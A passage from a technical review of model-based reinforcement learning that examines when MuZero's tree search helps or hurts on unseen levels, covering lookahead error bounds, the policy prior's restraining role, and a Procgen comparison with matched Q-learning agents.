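The maze results only partly support the claim that search does badly when the networks don't generalise. The simulator helped most where the networks had trained on the fewest mazes, so search did correct some of their errors. The claim also applies only when the search budget is limited, because in a small enough puzzle a search with the exact rules can try every possibility without guidance from the networks.

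### Is a model unnecessary if the networks generalise?

Some agents generalise well without an explicit model. *An investigation of model-free planning* introduced one called DRC, which runs a stack of recurrent layers several times before each move. In Sokoban, it solved 99% of test levels after training on 900,000 others. Although it trained on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

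DRC may still be looking ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to predict where it would later push each box. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent revised a route when it turned out to be blocked. Altering these internal plans changed the agent's behaviour accordingly. An agent may therefore not need a separate model and search procedure, but it may still need lookahead.

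Generalisation can also be partial, which the claim that a model becomes unnecessary does not account for. Search adds nothing if the policy already chooses the best move on every new level, but a value function can be too inaccurate to act on directly and still be good enough to guide a search. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) makes a related distinction between a general policy, which solves any problem of a given kind without search, and a general heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal well enough for a search to find a plan.

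Suppose an agent stands at a junction in an unfamiliar maze. The goal is six moves to the left and pays 1 point, while the right-hand path leads nowhere. The value function is correct within three moves of the goal and returns 0.5 everywhere else. With a discount of 0.97, looking one move ahead gives both directions the same score, 0.97 × 0.5, or about 0.49. Looking three moves ahead brings the search to a position where the value function is correct:

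$$Q_{\text{left}} = 0.97^3 \times 0.97^2 \approx 0.86 \qquad Q_{\text{right}} = 0.97^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.46$$

The search now chooses correctly, and its estimate for going left is exact. The value function has generalised only near the goal, but the model connects the agent's position to that region.

This works only if the value function does not overestimate the unfamiliar region by too much and the search can reach the region where the value function is accurate. If the value function returned 0.96 in the unfamiliar region, the dead end would score about 0.88 and the search would go the wrong way. If the accurate region were 20 moves away with two choices at each move, there would be about a million sequences to try unless the prior ruled most of them out. Both conditions may well fail for a MuZero agent that has trained on only five mazes.

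### Evidence that search can extend partial knowledge

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar. The agents had learned from recorded movements to reach any chosen position, but they were only reliable over short distances. The method samples recorded positions and uses the value function to estimate how many steps separate them. It then finds a shortest path to the goal, heavily penalizing long hops because their estimates are less reliable. The agent follows the path from one nearby point to the next, with its policy unchanged.

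In a giant maze, a simulated four-legged robot trained on short recordings reached its goal in 1.4% of attempts without this search and 78.6% with it. After training on longer recordings, it reached the goal in 65% of attempts without search, and search added less than one percentage point. Search was therefore valuable when the robot had learned short moves but not how to combine them. However, the robot was tested in the same maze it had trained on, and the search used positions recorded there instead of a learned model.

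*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced a set of hard, unseen Sokoban levels that a trained DRC agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. A large DRC network solved 80% of them without an explicit search. A much smaller DRC network solved 94% when it guided Levin tree search, a method that uses the exact rules of the game. The search took 10 hours, compared with less than 48 minutes for the large network, so part of the search's advantage came from extra computation.

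There are also theoretical reasons why a model might remain useful. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a game with very simple rules but an extremely complicated best policy. The state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the two actions change it as follows:

$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1 \qquad f(s,1) = (2s + 2^{-H}) \bmod 1$$

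Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards still matter. Doubling $s$ shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and the reward is approximately the first digit. The second action also changes a digit far to the right, which affects the reward only about $H$ steps later. So the best action depends on digit $H+1$ of the current state.

The graph of the rule for each action has at most three straight pieces, but the graph of the best policy has $2^{H+1}$. With a discount of 0.95, $H$ is 20 and the policy has about two million pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that no network of fixed depth and reasonable width can represent even a near-optimal policy as $H$ grows. Searching $k$ steps ahead before using a learned value function can multiply the number of pieces in the policy by $2^k$.

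In such a game, an agent could learn the rules perfectly and still need search to play well. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a broad class of problems. They also found that networks approximated the dynamics and rewards of several simulated-robot tasks more accurately than they approximated the best achievable values. Dong and colleagues point out that the values can also be easier to learn than the model, when a game has complicated dynamics that hardly affect the reward.

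*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence on unseen mazes. Its agents trained on 25 random layouts, then had to navigate to chosen goals in 20 new ones using only overhead images. Agents that planned with a learned model beat several agents that relied on learned policies. The two groups trained differently, so search at test time may not explain the whole difference. Still, a learned model can evidently remain useful in new mazes where learned policies struggle, although MuZero's model did not remain useful in new Minipacman mazes.

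## Why more search can lead to worse moves

In the new Minipacman mazes, very large searches lowered scores even when the search used the exact simulator. This is puzzling because there is good reason to expect looking further ahead to help. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaZero plays much better when it searches than when it relies on its trained network alone, and that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, became much stronger when it simulated many moves ahead before choosing one. On this view, long lookahead makes up for the flaws that training inevitably leaves in a network.

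### What lookahead can guarantee

Suppose an agent has an exact model, and its value function is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. Before each move, the agent examines every sequence of $h$ actions, sums the discounted rewards and adds the value function's estimate for the final state, multiplied by $\gamma^h$. The rewards are exact, so the only error comes from that final estimate. The agent's estimate for each possible move is therefore wrong by at most $\gamma^h\varepsilon$.

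In the worst case, the estimate for the best move is too low by this amount and the estimate for another move is too high by the same amount. The agent may then choose a move that is worse by up to $2\gamma^h\varepsilon$. It could repeat the mistake at every step, but later losses count for less, so the total is

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\gamma^h\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) \;=\; \frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

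*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits a bound of this kind to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. Each extra level of search multiplies the worst-case loss by $\gamma$, so if the model is exact and the search is complete, searching deeper can only tighten the bound.

The improvement is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The table uses Minipacman's discount of 0.97 and its five actions.

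| Search depth $h$ | Worst-case loss | Share of the depth-zero figure | Action sequences of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 ε | 100% | – |
| 1 | 64.7 ε | 97% | 5 |
| 5 | 57.2 ε | 86% | 3,125 |
| 10 | 49.2 ε | 74% | about 10 million |
| 23 | 33.1 ε | 50% | about 12 quadrillion |

A complete search five steps deep only reduces the figure to 86% of what it is at depth zero. Halving it would take 23 steps, which is too deep for any complete search. An agent that searches this way depends on its value function almost as much as one that looks a single step ahead.

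Agents usually do much better than the worst case. For example, if the value function overestimates every state by the same amount, the ranking of the moves does not change and the error does no harm. *GOALPOST* (2026) similarly argues that planning with a learned model depends on how the model's errors differ between candidate actions, and that a model with a low average error on recorded data can still be bad at telling those actions apart.

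The guarantee also assumes that the search checks every sequence. Chang and colleagues give an example in which it samples sequences at random instead. At each step, one of ten actions moves the agent along a chain towards a reward, and any other action traps it forever. Both the model and the value function are perfect. With 1,000 random sequences of three actions, the search has a 63% chance of finding one that avoids the trap. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. An agent that only compared the values of the next states would always choose correctly. So a deeper search can do worse even without errors in the model or value function, unless something like a policy prior narrows the search.

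### How model error grows with depth

MuZero's model is not exact, and its errors build up as the search goes deeper. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a version of the guarantee for imperfect models. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's one-step predictions, which is roughly the chance that it gets the next state wrong. After $t$ imagined steps, the chance that the model has gone wrong somewhere is at most $t\delta$. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) writes out the error that this causes in the value of an $h$-step plan:

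$$C(h) = R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\, t\,\delta \;+\; \gamma^h h\,\delta\, V_{\max}$$

$R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value. The sum accounts for wrong rewards along the way, and the last term accounts for the risk of ending up in the wrong state and using its value instead of the right one.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the value function's own error, $\gamma^h\varepsilon$, then gives a simple total:

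$$\gamma^h\,\varepsilon \;+\; (1-\gamma^h)\,\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The error bound is a weighted average of the value function's error and the model's accumulated error. With no lookahead, all the weight is on the value function's error. Deeper search shifts weight to the model's accumulated error, so it improves the bound only if that error is the smaller of the two.

With a discount of 0.97 and a model that goes wrong once in 1,000 steps, the accumulated model error is about 1.1, or 3% of the largest possible value. If the model goes wrong once in 100 steps, the figure is 32%. The value function would then have to be very inaccurate for a deep search to have the better guarantee.

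*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the undiscounted value error over a horizon of $H$ steps by $H(H-1)/2$ times the one-step error. The bound grows from 10 times the one-step error at 5 steps to 45 times at 10 steps.

These formulas assume the same one-step error throughout, so extra depth either always improves the guarantee or always weakens it. But in experiments, scores often rise with the search budget and then fall. One likely reason is that the learned model gets worse as it moves away from what it saw in training. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero to predict five steps ahead, along with a decoder that turned its internal states back into pictures of the game. In the three Atari games, the decoded pictures matched the real game fairly well five steps ahead but drifted over longer predictions. In Go and Gomoku, they stayed close for much longer.

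A larger simulation budget also widens the search to include moves that a small search would ignore, and the estimates for those moves may be especially poor.

### Search without the policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues tested this by replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. They used the same trained agents and familiar tasks as in their tests of larger budgets.

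| | MuZero's tree search | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions it tries | those favoured by the prior and by earlier results | all of them, in arbitrary order |
| How it combines results | average | maximum |
| Which move it picks | by number of visits | the one with the highest estimated value |

Hamrick and colleagues found that scores collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search. Model error can't explain the collapse, because it happened with the exact simulator as well as with the learned model. Breadth-first search does not use the prior, so with the simulator the value function was the only learned component left.

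Sokoban is the clearest case. It has five actions, so five simulations evaluate each action once, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents that did this played much worse than agents that followed the prior. Each action has only one estimate at this budget, so the maximum and the average of its estimates are the same. The value function must have ranked the five moves badly, even though it works well inside MuZero's usual search.

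Hamrick and colleagues attribute the worse moves to larger value errors for actions the policy rarely takes. MuZero trains its value function on states the agent has reached. The agent almost never sees the states that those actions lead to, so training does little to correct its value estimates there. Breadth-first search gives those estimates the same weight as the reliable ones.

Small differences in value between moves probably make this worse. In Sokoban, the agents used a discount of 0.99, so a wasted move that the agent can undo on the next turn delays all later rewards by two steps and lowers their value by about 2%. A value function with errors of a few percent can't reliably tell this move from the right one. The policy prior doesn't have this problem, because it is trained directly to predict which moves the search favored.

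With larger budgets, the search also tends to pick a move whose value it has overestimated, because it takes the highest of many noisy estimates. If five moves are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too high. With 25 moves, the average overestimate is about 2 standard deviations.

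MuZero's search averages its results instead, so some errors cancel out. Guei and colleagues measured this in three games by comparing the values MuZero predicted while looking ahead with the values it gave to the real positions. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much more accurate than single predictions, because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made little difference, apparently because the errors all went in the same direction. Averaging therefore can't correct for a value function that consistently overrates a certain kind of position.

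### Where MuZero's learned model goes wrong

The breadth-first test with the simulator isolates the value function, whereas He and colleagues isolated the learned model. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Atari's Breakout. None of these games involved randomness.

To measure the model's error, they started from a state the agent had reached and chose a sequence of $h$ actions. They added up the discounted rewards that the real game would pay for these actions, did the same with the rewards the model predicted, and took the difference:

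$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Here $r$ is a real reward and $\hat r$ a predicted one. To measure the error for a whole policy, they averaged the two sums over the sequences the policy would produce. The measurement doesn't use the value function.

The first test used the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. The model's predictions were almost perfect over one or two steps but got steadily worse over longer stretches, even within the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) used in training. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for that policy.

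He and colleagues then tried every action sequence of a fixed length (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the other two games) and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices had become more predictable and the training data less varied.

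Most action sequences that an agent is unlikely to choose are bad play, and it might not need to predict them accurately. So the researchers also tested whether a model from early in training could correctly evaluate the better policies that the same agent learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout over five steps, but it became more pronounced in all three games when the researchers extended the predictions to 50 steps. These errors matter more for search than errors on bad play, because search is meant to find something better than the current policy. If the model gives a better policy the wrong value, searching longer won't reveal that it is better.

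### Search with and without the prior

He and colleagues next measured how these errors affect play. They ran tree search with either the learned model or the real game, and with either MuZero's policy prior or a uniform prior that gives every action equal probability. They also removed the value network. At each new leaf, the search played random moves in the model for up to 16, 128 or 32 steps, depending on the game, and used the resulting rewards to estimate the leaf's value.

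| | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | worked to some degree, far below search in the real game | beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | failed completely | beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | failed completely | improved with more simulations but did not beat the prior alone |

Even where search with MuZero's prior beat the prior alone, the gain was small compared with what search achieved in the real game.

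In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the real game. Extra simulations soon made up for much of the loss with the real game, as one would expect if the prior only saves time, but the gap remained with the learned model. The prior must therefore do more than save time, and He and colleagues argue that it keeps the search away from actions the model predicts badly. A further test on Cart Pole, early in training, supports this. When the prior guided the search, the simulated paths stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour and the model's errors along them were smaller.

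Removing the value network makes these results easier to interpret but less representative of normal MuZero. Random play is a poor guide to the value of a position in Lunar Lander, where a few bad moves can crash the spacecraft. Full MuZero, with its value network, clearly outperformed its own prior in all three games throughout training. In Breakout, search using the learned model without the value network did not beat the prior, so much of the usual benefit of search probably comes from the value network.

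None of these tests used unseen levels. Both the breadth-first test and the experiments by He and colleagues found large errors on actions the agents rarely took, in games they knew well. Unseen levels are likely to add errors in unfamiliar states. Guei and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this. Their final models generally made larger errors on positions from the first games of training, which looked quite different from recent ones.

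### An example with one misjudged action

This example shows how, and for how long, the prior protects the search from a wrong estimate. Suppose an agent has five actions, the prior strongly favours one of them, and the search has a wrong estimate for one of the others.

| Action | Prior | True value | Value the search finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rare, misjudged | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
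| Three other rare actions | 0.02 each | 0.30 | 0.30 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the exploration constant stays at 1.25, the values are unscaled, and an untried action has a value of zero. Every simulation through an action returns that action's value in the last column.

At first, all the simulations go to the preferred action. After $n$ of them, the scores are

$$\text{preferred: } 0.60 + 1.25 \times 0.92 \times \frac{\sqrt n}{1+n} \qquad\quad \text{each rare action: } 1.25 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt n$$

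After 50 simulations, the preferred action scores 0.76 and each rare action 0.18. The scores meet at roughly 0.645 after about 665 simulations. The search then tries all four rare actions in quick succession and estimates that one is worth 0.70. Nearly every later simulation goes to this misjudged action, which overtakes the preferred action's 665 visits after about 1,340 simulations in total.

An agent that picks the most visited action therefore plays the right move with up to about 1,300 simulations and the wrong one with more. If it instead samples its move in proportion to the visits, it gets worse gradually, and already picks the wrong move a third of the time with 1,000 simulations. Breadth-first search picks the misjudged action after only five simulations, which is enough to evaluate every action once.

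The exact numbers depend on the example's simplifications. MuZero's exploration constant rises slightly with the number of visits, so the first try would come earlier, at about 640 simulations. Rescaling the values could shift it much more. The example also assumes that the error persists. In a real search, later simulations extend further ahead from the misjudged action and may reveal that it is poor. More search then corrects the mistake if the model and the value function are reliable further down that path.

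### The prior as a restraint

Researchers first added the prior to reduce the number of simulations that search needs. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) describes how they only later justified MuZero's selection rule as a trade-off between estimated value and closeness to the prior.

One version of this trade-off has a simple exact solution, which Hamrick and colleagues used to compute training targets in some of their experiments:

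$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; p(a)\, e^{\,Q(a)/\tau}$$

Here $p$ is the prior, and the constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the estimates can outweigh it. In the example above, the misjudged action seems better by 0.10, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The odds in favour of the preferred action fall from 46 to 1 under the prior to about 17 to 1, so the agent would make the mistake only about 6% of the time. A much larger error could still outweigh the prior.

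*Skill-JEPA* (2026) supports this view of the prior for another kind of planner, which draws candidate actions from a starting distribution and then refines that distribution. The paper proves that the model's average error on the first candidates is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty, which grows with the mismatch between the starting distribution and the data and is zero when they match. The proof covers only a single prediction step and does not directly apply once refinement begins. Refinement also raises the risk that the planner will exploit model errors, since more efficient optimisers do so more readily, as *GOALPOST* notes.

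Some newer versions of tree search fill in estimated values for actions they never tried. This works well for training, but it can give those actions a substantial probability of being played. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that this can be catastrophic in games where one bad move, such as stepping off a cliff, ends the game. Its agent uses the filled-in values to train the policy but only plays moves that the search has tried.

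Another remedy is to make the value function more cautious, since search can make it overestimate future rewards. Chang and colleagues found this in nearly every environment when they added search to MR.Q, a control agent that normally acts without it. The search chose different actions from the policy that the value function was learning to evaluate. Search improved the agent only in Ant, a walking task where the overestimation was smallest. TD-MPC2, which normally searches, also did worse with search on five tasks, where its overestimation was high.

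To solve this, they trained ten value functions and always used the lowest estimate. When the functions disagree about an unfamiliar action, the lowest estimate is likely to be pessimistic, so the search is less likely to choose that action. The table shows average scores, scaled differently for each group of tasks.

| | Gym (5 tasks) | Humanoid robot with hands |
|---|---|---|
| MR.Q without search | 1.46 | 0.31 |
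| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| With search, ten value functions and minor changes | 1.54 | 0.58 |

The final agent scored 0.63 points lower on the Gym tasks when it went back to two value functions, so the extra functions account for much of the improvement. However, the agents also searched during training, so the results combine the effects of better data and better choices at test time. The agents were tested on the same tasks they had trained on.

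### When the right move is one the prior disfavours

On an unseen level, an action with a low prior may be the right move. Suppose the estimate of 0.70 in the example above is correct because a door that was always closed in training is now open, and the rare action leads through it to a quicker route. The search proceeds exactly as before, ignoring the action for the first 665 simulations and needing about 1,340 to prefer it. The agent cannot tell from the visit counts or the values whether it has found a better route or an error.

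The search can also reveal that the preferred action is worse than it used to be, for instance because a wall now blocks the usual path. Rare actions then become competitive sooner. The delay below assumes the same prior and simplifications.

| Value the search finds for the preferred action | Simulations before it first tries a rare action |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | about 665 |
| 0.30 | about 227 |
| 0.10 | about 82 |
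| 0 | about 46 |

With Minipacman's usual 10 simulations, the search in this example never tries a rare action, even if the preferred one is worthless. With Atari's 50, it tries one only in the most extreme case. At these budgets, test-time search mostly compares moves that already have a reasonable prior probability. It can correct the prior when two corridors have similar probabilities, but not when the prior strongly favors the wrong move.

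Raising the budget or flattening the prior would let the search reach the right move sooner, but also misjudged moves. Whether this helps depends on how good the estimates are for actions the prior disfavours. The results from breadth-first search and from He and colleagues' uniform prior show that it can make play much worse when those estimates are poor. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested an agent with exact rules in mazes altered after training and found that dropping the prior helped in only some layouts.

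Pessimistic value functions have the same problem. They penalise actions whose values are uncertain, and on an unseen level the right action may be one of them. If the whole level is unfamiliar, the ten functions may give conflicting estimates for every action, and the lowest estimate is then little help in choosing one.

Training on more varied levels could ease the conflict, because an action that is rare on one level may be common on another. The training data for the value function and the model would then include more examples of that action's results, and the prior would be less likely to rule it out. An experimenter could measure how much variety helps by training agents on different numbers of levels and repeating He and colleagues' error measurements on unseen levels, with separate results for actions to which the prior gives high and low probability.

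## MuZero against a matched Q-learning agent on unseen Procgen levels

Anand and colleagues ran MuZero on all 16 Procgen games, a broader test than Minipacman, which is one small game. They compared it with two closely similar agents that don't use tree search. Every agent trained on 500 hard-mode levels of a game for 30 million frames and was then scored on unseen levels. MuZero ran 50 simulations before each move.

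### Three agents built from the same parts

Q-learning is a standard model-free method that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It needs no policy network. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but takes a random one with a small probability $\varepsilon$, a rule called ε-greedy.

Anand and colleagues made their Q-learning agent, QL, by taking parts out of MuZero. It shares MuZero's code, network architecture and replay strategy. It also keeps a small piece of the learned model, because it splits each action's value into a predicted reward and the value of the predicted next state $s'$:

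$$Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,V(s')$$

QL therefore looks one step ahead whenever it compares actions, but never further. Its training target adds up five real rewards and then assumes the best available action:

$$Q_{\text{target}}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^5 \max_a Q_\xi(s_{t+5},a)$$

The symbol $\xi$ marks a target network, a copy of the weights that the agent refreshes only every 100 training steps so that the targets don't shift too quickly.

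The next agent, QL+Model, trains its model to predict five steps ahead instead of one. It still chooses its moves as QL does, so the longer predictions can help only by improving what the networks learn.

| | QL | QL+Model | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the model learns to predict | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy network | none | none | trained to match the search |
| End of the value target | value of the best action | value of the best action | value of the state |
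| How it chooses moves | ε-greedy | ε-greedy | tree search |

The MuZero agent is the Reanalyze variant.

### Average scores

The table shows mean normalised scores across the 16 games. Each figure is the median over three training runs (five for MuZero), with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| | Training levels | Unseen levels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| QL | 0.51 (0.49–0.51) | 0.36 (0.35–0.37) | 0.15 |
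| QL+Model | 0.60 (0.59–0.60) | 0.45 (0.44–0.47) | 0.15 |
| MuZero | 0.72 (0.70–0.75) | 0.50 (0.48–0.55) | 0.22 |

Anand and colleagues report the averages but not the differences between agents on each type of level. Learning a five-step model adds 0.09 on both training and unseen levels. Going from there to full MuZero adds 0.12 on training levels but only 0.05 on unseen ones. MuZero's advantage is therefore less than half as large on unseen levels, though it should have been larger there if search mainly repaired mistakes on unfamiliar levels.

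On unseen levels, MuZero's worst run scored 0.48 and QL+Model's best scored 0.47, so MuZero is probably ahead. Its lead ranges from 0.01 to 0.11 depending on which runs are compared. On training levels, the lead ranges from 0.10 to 0.16. Because the two ranges barely overlap, the lead is likely smaller on unseen levels.

QL+Model scored higher on unseen levels than on training levels in seven of the 16 games, by as much as 0.15 in Chaser. MuZero did so in only one game, by 0.01. This is odd, because an agent has no obvious reason to play better on levels it has never seen. Perhaps the training scores came from episodes in which the Q-learning agents were still exploring with random moves. If so, those scores understate what the Q-learning agents had learned, and MuZero's true lead on training levels is smaller than 0.12.

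### Chaser and Fruitbot

The averages combine games with very different results. On unseen levels, MuZero beats QL+Model by at least 0.12 in nine games, comes within 0.04 of it in five, and loses heavily in two.

| Game | QL+Model, training | MuZero, training | QL+Model, unseen | MuZero, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Fruitbot | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
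| Maze | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Heist | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Miner | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Jumper | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

MuZero lost heavily to QL+Model in two games: Chaser, which is similar to Ms. Pacman, and Fruitbot, in which a robot collects fruit while steering through gaps in walls. Based on the hard-mode constants listed in *Impoola* (2025), MuZero earned about 8 points per level in Fruitbot and QL+Model earned about 19.

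Chaser and Fruitbot have a large effect on the average. Calculated from the per-game medians, MuZero's lead on unseen levels is 0.07 (slightly above the 0.05 from the averages, because medians don't add up exactly). The lead would be 0.14 without Chaser and Fruitbot, and 0.03 without Miner and Bossfight, MuZero's two best games. Dropping games after seeing their results isn't a valid way to measure the lead, but it shows how much an average over 16 games depends on a few of them.

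MuZero scores almost as badly on the training levels of Chaser and Fruitbot as on the unseen levels, so generalisation is not its main problem in these games. Anand and colleagues argue that MuZero's learned model is poor in the games where it does far worse than Q-learning, and that the model's errors compound during search. They cite as evidence a large improvement when the agent also learns to reconstruct the image on the screen.

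The paper's own scores only partly support this. The reconstruction loss raises MuZero's score on unseen Fruitbot levels from 0.31 to 0.57, but the Chaser score stays at 0.24. Two other self-supervised losses raise the Chaser score to 0.89, so better internal states clearly matter there, but image reconstruction doesn't produce them.

Anand and colleagues got more direct evidence by training a decoder to turn MuZero's internal states back into images. In Chaser, the decoded image showed the player's exact position at the current step but not five steps ahead. Search can hardly plan an escape from enemies without the player's position.

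On unseen Chaser levels, adding a five-step model to Q-learning (QL+Model) raised its score from 0.17 to 0.68. MuZero also learns a five-step model, from the same kind of reward and value predictions, but it scored 0.24. The cause of its low score must therefore involve something QL+Model lacks, such as the policy network or the search. Search during training is a plausible cause because a bad search would have spoiled both the policy targets and the choice of training data. In that case, switching off search after training would not necessarily help, since the networks would already have learned from the bad targets and data.

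### Maze and Heist

Maze and Heist look more like planning problems than the other Procgen games do, and MuZero's normalized scores on unseen levels of both are below zero. Each game gives 10 points for success and 0 otherwise, so the scores can be converted into success rates.

| | Training levels | Unseen levels | Policy that can't see the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, MuZero | 75% | 25% | 40% |
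| Maze, QL+Model | 58% | 17% | 40% |
| Heist, MuZero | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Heist, QL+Model | 31% | 6% | 20% |

(Some of the Maze runs stopped early, so Anand and colleagues scored every agent on that game at 27 million frames.)

In Maze, MuZero's lead over the Q-learning agent falls from 0.28 on training levels to 0.14 on unseen ones. In Heist, MuZero has no lead on either training or unseen levels. With 50 simulations per move and a model trained on 500 levels, tree search fell far short of solving unseen mazes.

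*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) uses easy-mode levels to compare PPO, a widely used model-free method that trains a policy directly, with an agent that moves completely at random. On unseen Heist levels, the random agent succeeded 32% of the time. PPO succeeded 29% of the time when it sampled its moves from its policy, but only 5% when it always took the most probable move. An agent that always takes the most probable move may repeat the same failed route until time runs out, while a random one can reach the goal by chance. Keshari calls this explanation plausible but did not isolate its effect.

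A negative score in Maze or Heist could therefore mean that the agent was confidently wrong, which is worse than being uncertain. Search can add to the problem if it concentrates its visits on a bad move.

PPO, which doesn't use tree search, also fails on unseen levels of Heist. After Keshari trained it for 25 million steps, it scored 6.94 points on training levels, against 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels it scored 3.00, no better than chance. So MuZero's failure on Heist isn't evidence of a fault specific to search. Anand and colleagues did not run the search with the exact simulator, so the cause could be the value function, the prior or the learned model.

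### Miner and Jumper

Miner and Jumper provide the best evidence in this comparison that search helps. In Miner, the player digs through earth for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. In Jumper, the player explores a cave-like level to find a carrot. MuZero's lead over QL+Model grows from 0.36 on training levels to 0.44 on unseen levels in Miner, and from 0.14 to 0.23 in Jumper, as one would expect if search were repairing errors.

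The agents also differ in how they choose moves from their estimates. An ε-greedy agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, whereas MuZero normally samples its move from the search's visit counts, so its moves vary more when the visits are spread across several actions. This difference alone could matter a lot in Miner. With identical PPO networks on identical unseen levels, Keshari measured 5.93 points when the agent sampled its moves and 0.60 when it took the most probable one, compared with 1.17 for random play. The gap between the two rules is about 0.46 on the normalised easy-mode scale, roughly as large as MuZero's whole lead.

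In Fruitbot, by contrast, PPO scored 2.9 points higher, or about 0.09 in normalized score, when it always took the most probable move. The gap between MuZero and Q-learning is in the same direction, but at 0.41 it is far too large for a difference of 0.09 to explain.

This evidence doesn't show that the rule for picking moves explains MuZero's results. PPO learns a policy that is meant to be sampled, while for a Q-learning agent the greedy action is the trained policy, as Keshari points out. The PPO agents were also weaker, with only 8 million steps of training, and played in easy mode. Still, when a comparison changes both the search and the rule for picking moves, we can't attribute the whole difference to looking ahead.

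### Why 0.05 is not the effect of test-time search

MuZero differs from QL+Model in more than its use of search to choose moves on the unseen levels. It also trains a policy network on the results of its search, which shapes the internal states that all its predictions share. Its value target ends with the value of a state, while QL+Model's uses the highest of several action values and so tends to be too high. MuZero also uses search to choose moves during training, so it learns from different data.

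Anand and colleagues present the comparison as a test of "planning", which they define broadly to include choosing actions with a model, using a model to generate training data, and training on losses that depend on a model. They conclude that the best results come from also using the model "for action selection and/or policy optimization". Their experiment can't separate the effects of these two uses, so the "and/or" is accurate.

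Test-time search could contribute more than the 0.05 difference, because that difference is the sum of several effects, and some may be negative. If the other changes lowered MuZero's score by 0.05 on unseen levels, as they might in games like Chaser, test-time search would have to add 0.10 to produce the same total. If they raised it by 0.08, test-time search would have lowered it by 0.03. In the ablation on familiar tasks by Hamrick and colleagues, most of the gain came from search during training, but the split may be different on unseen Procgen levels.

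The shared settings may also favour MuZero. All the agents used the network architecture and settings from earlier MuZero work on Atari, with no tuning for individual Procgen games. Sharing them makes the agents easier to compare, but settings chosen for MuZero may not be the best for Q-learning.

The same paper also tests both agents on a simulated robot arm that has to reach for, push or pick up an object, with goal positions not seen in training. MuZero succeeded every time and QL between 97.5% and 99.9% of the time. This test doesn't help settle the question because search had almost no room to improve the results.

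### Why the Q-learning agent did so well

Even plain QL scored 0.36 on unseen levels, well above PPO's 0.22 and slightly above the 0.345 of PLR, which improves generalisation by choosing which levels to practise on. PPO and PLR had both trained for 200 million frames, nearly seven times as many as QL.

John Schulman, who co-wrote the Procgen benchmark and the original PPO paper, questioned this result in the comments on gwern's forum post *EfficientZero* (2021). Entrants had won a 2020 Procgen contest with modified versions of PPO and its successor PPG, not with Q-learning. Schulman couldn't see how to reconcile that with a paper in which Q-learning did much better, and asked whether an implementation detail made the difference.

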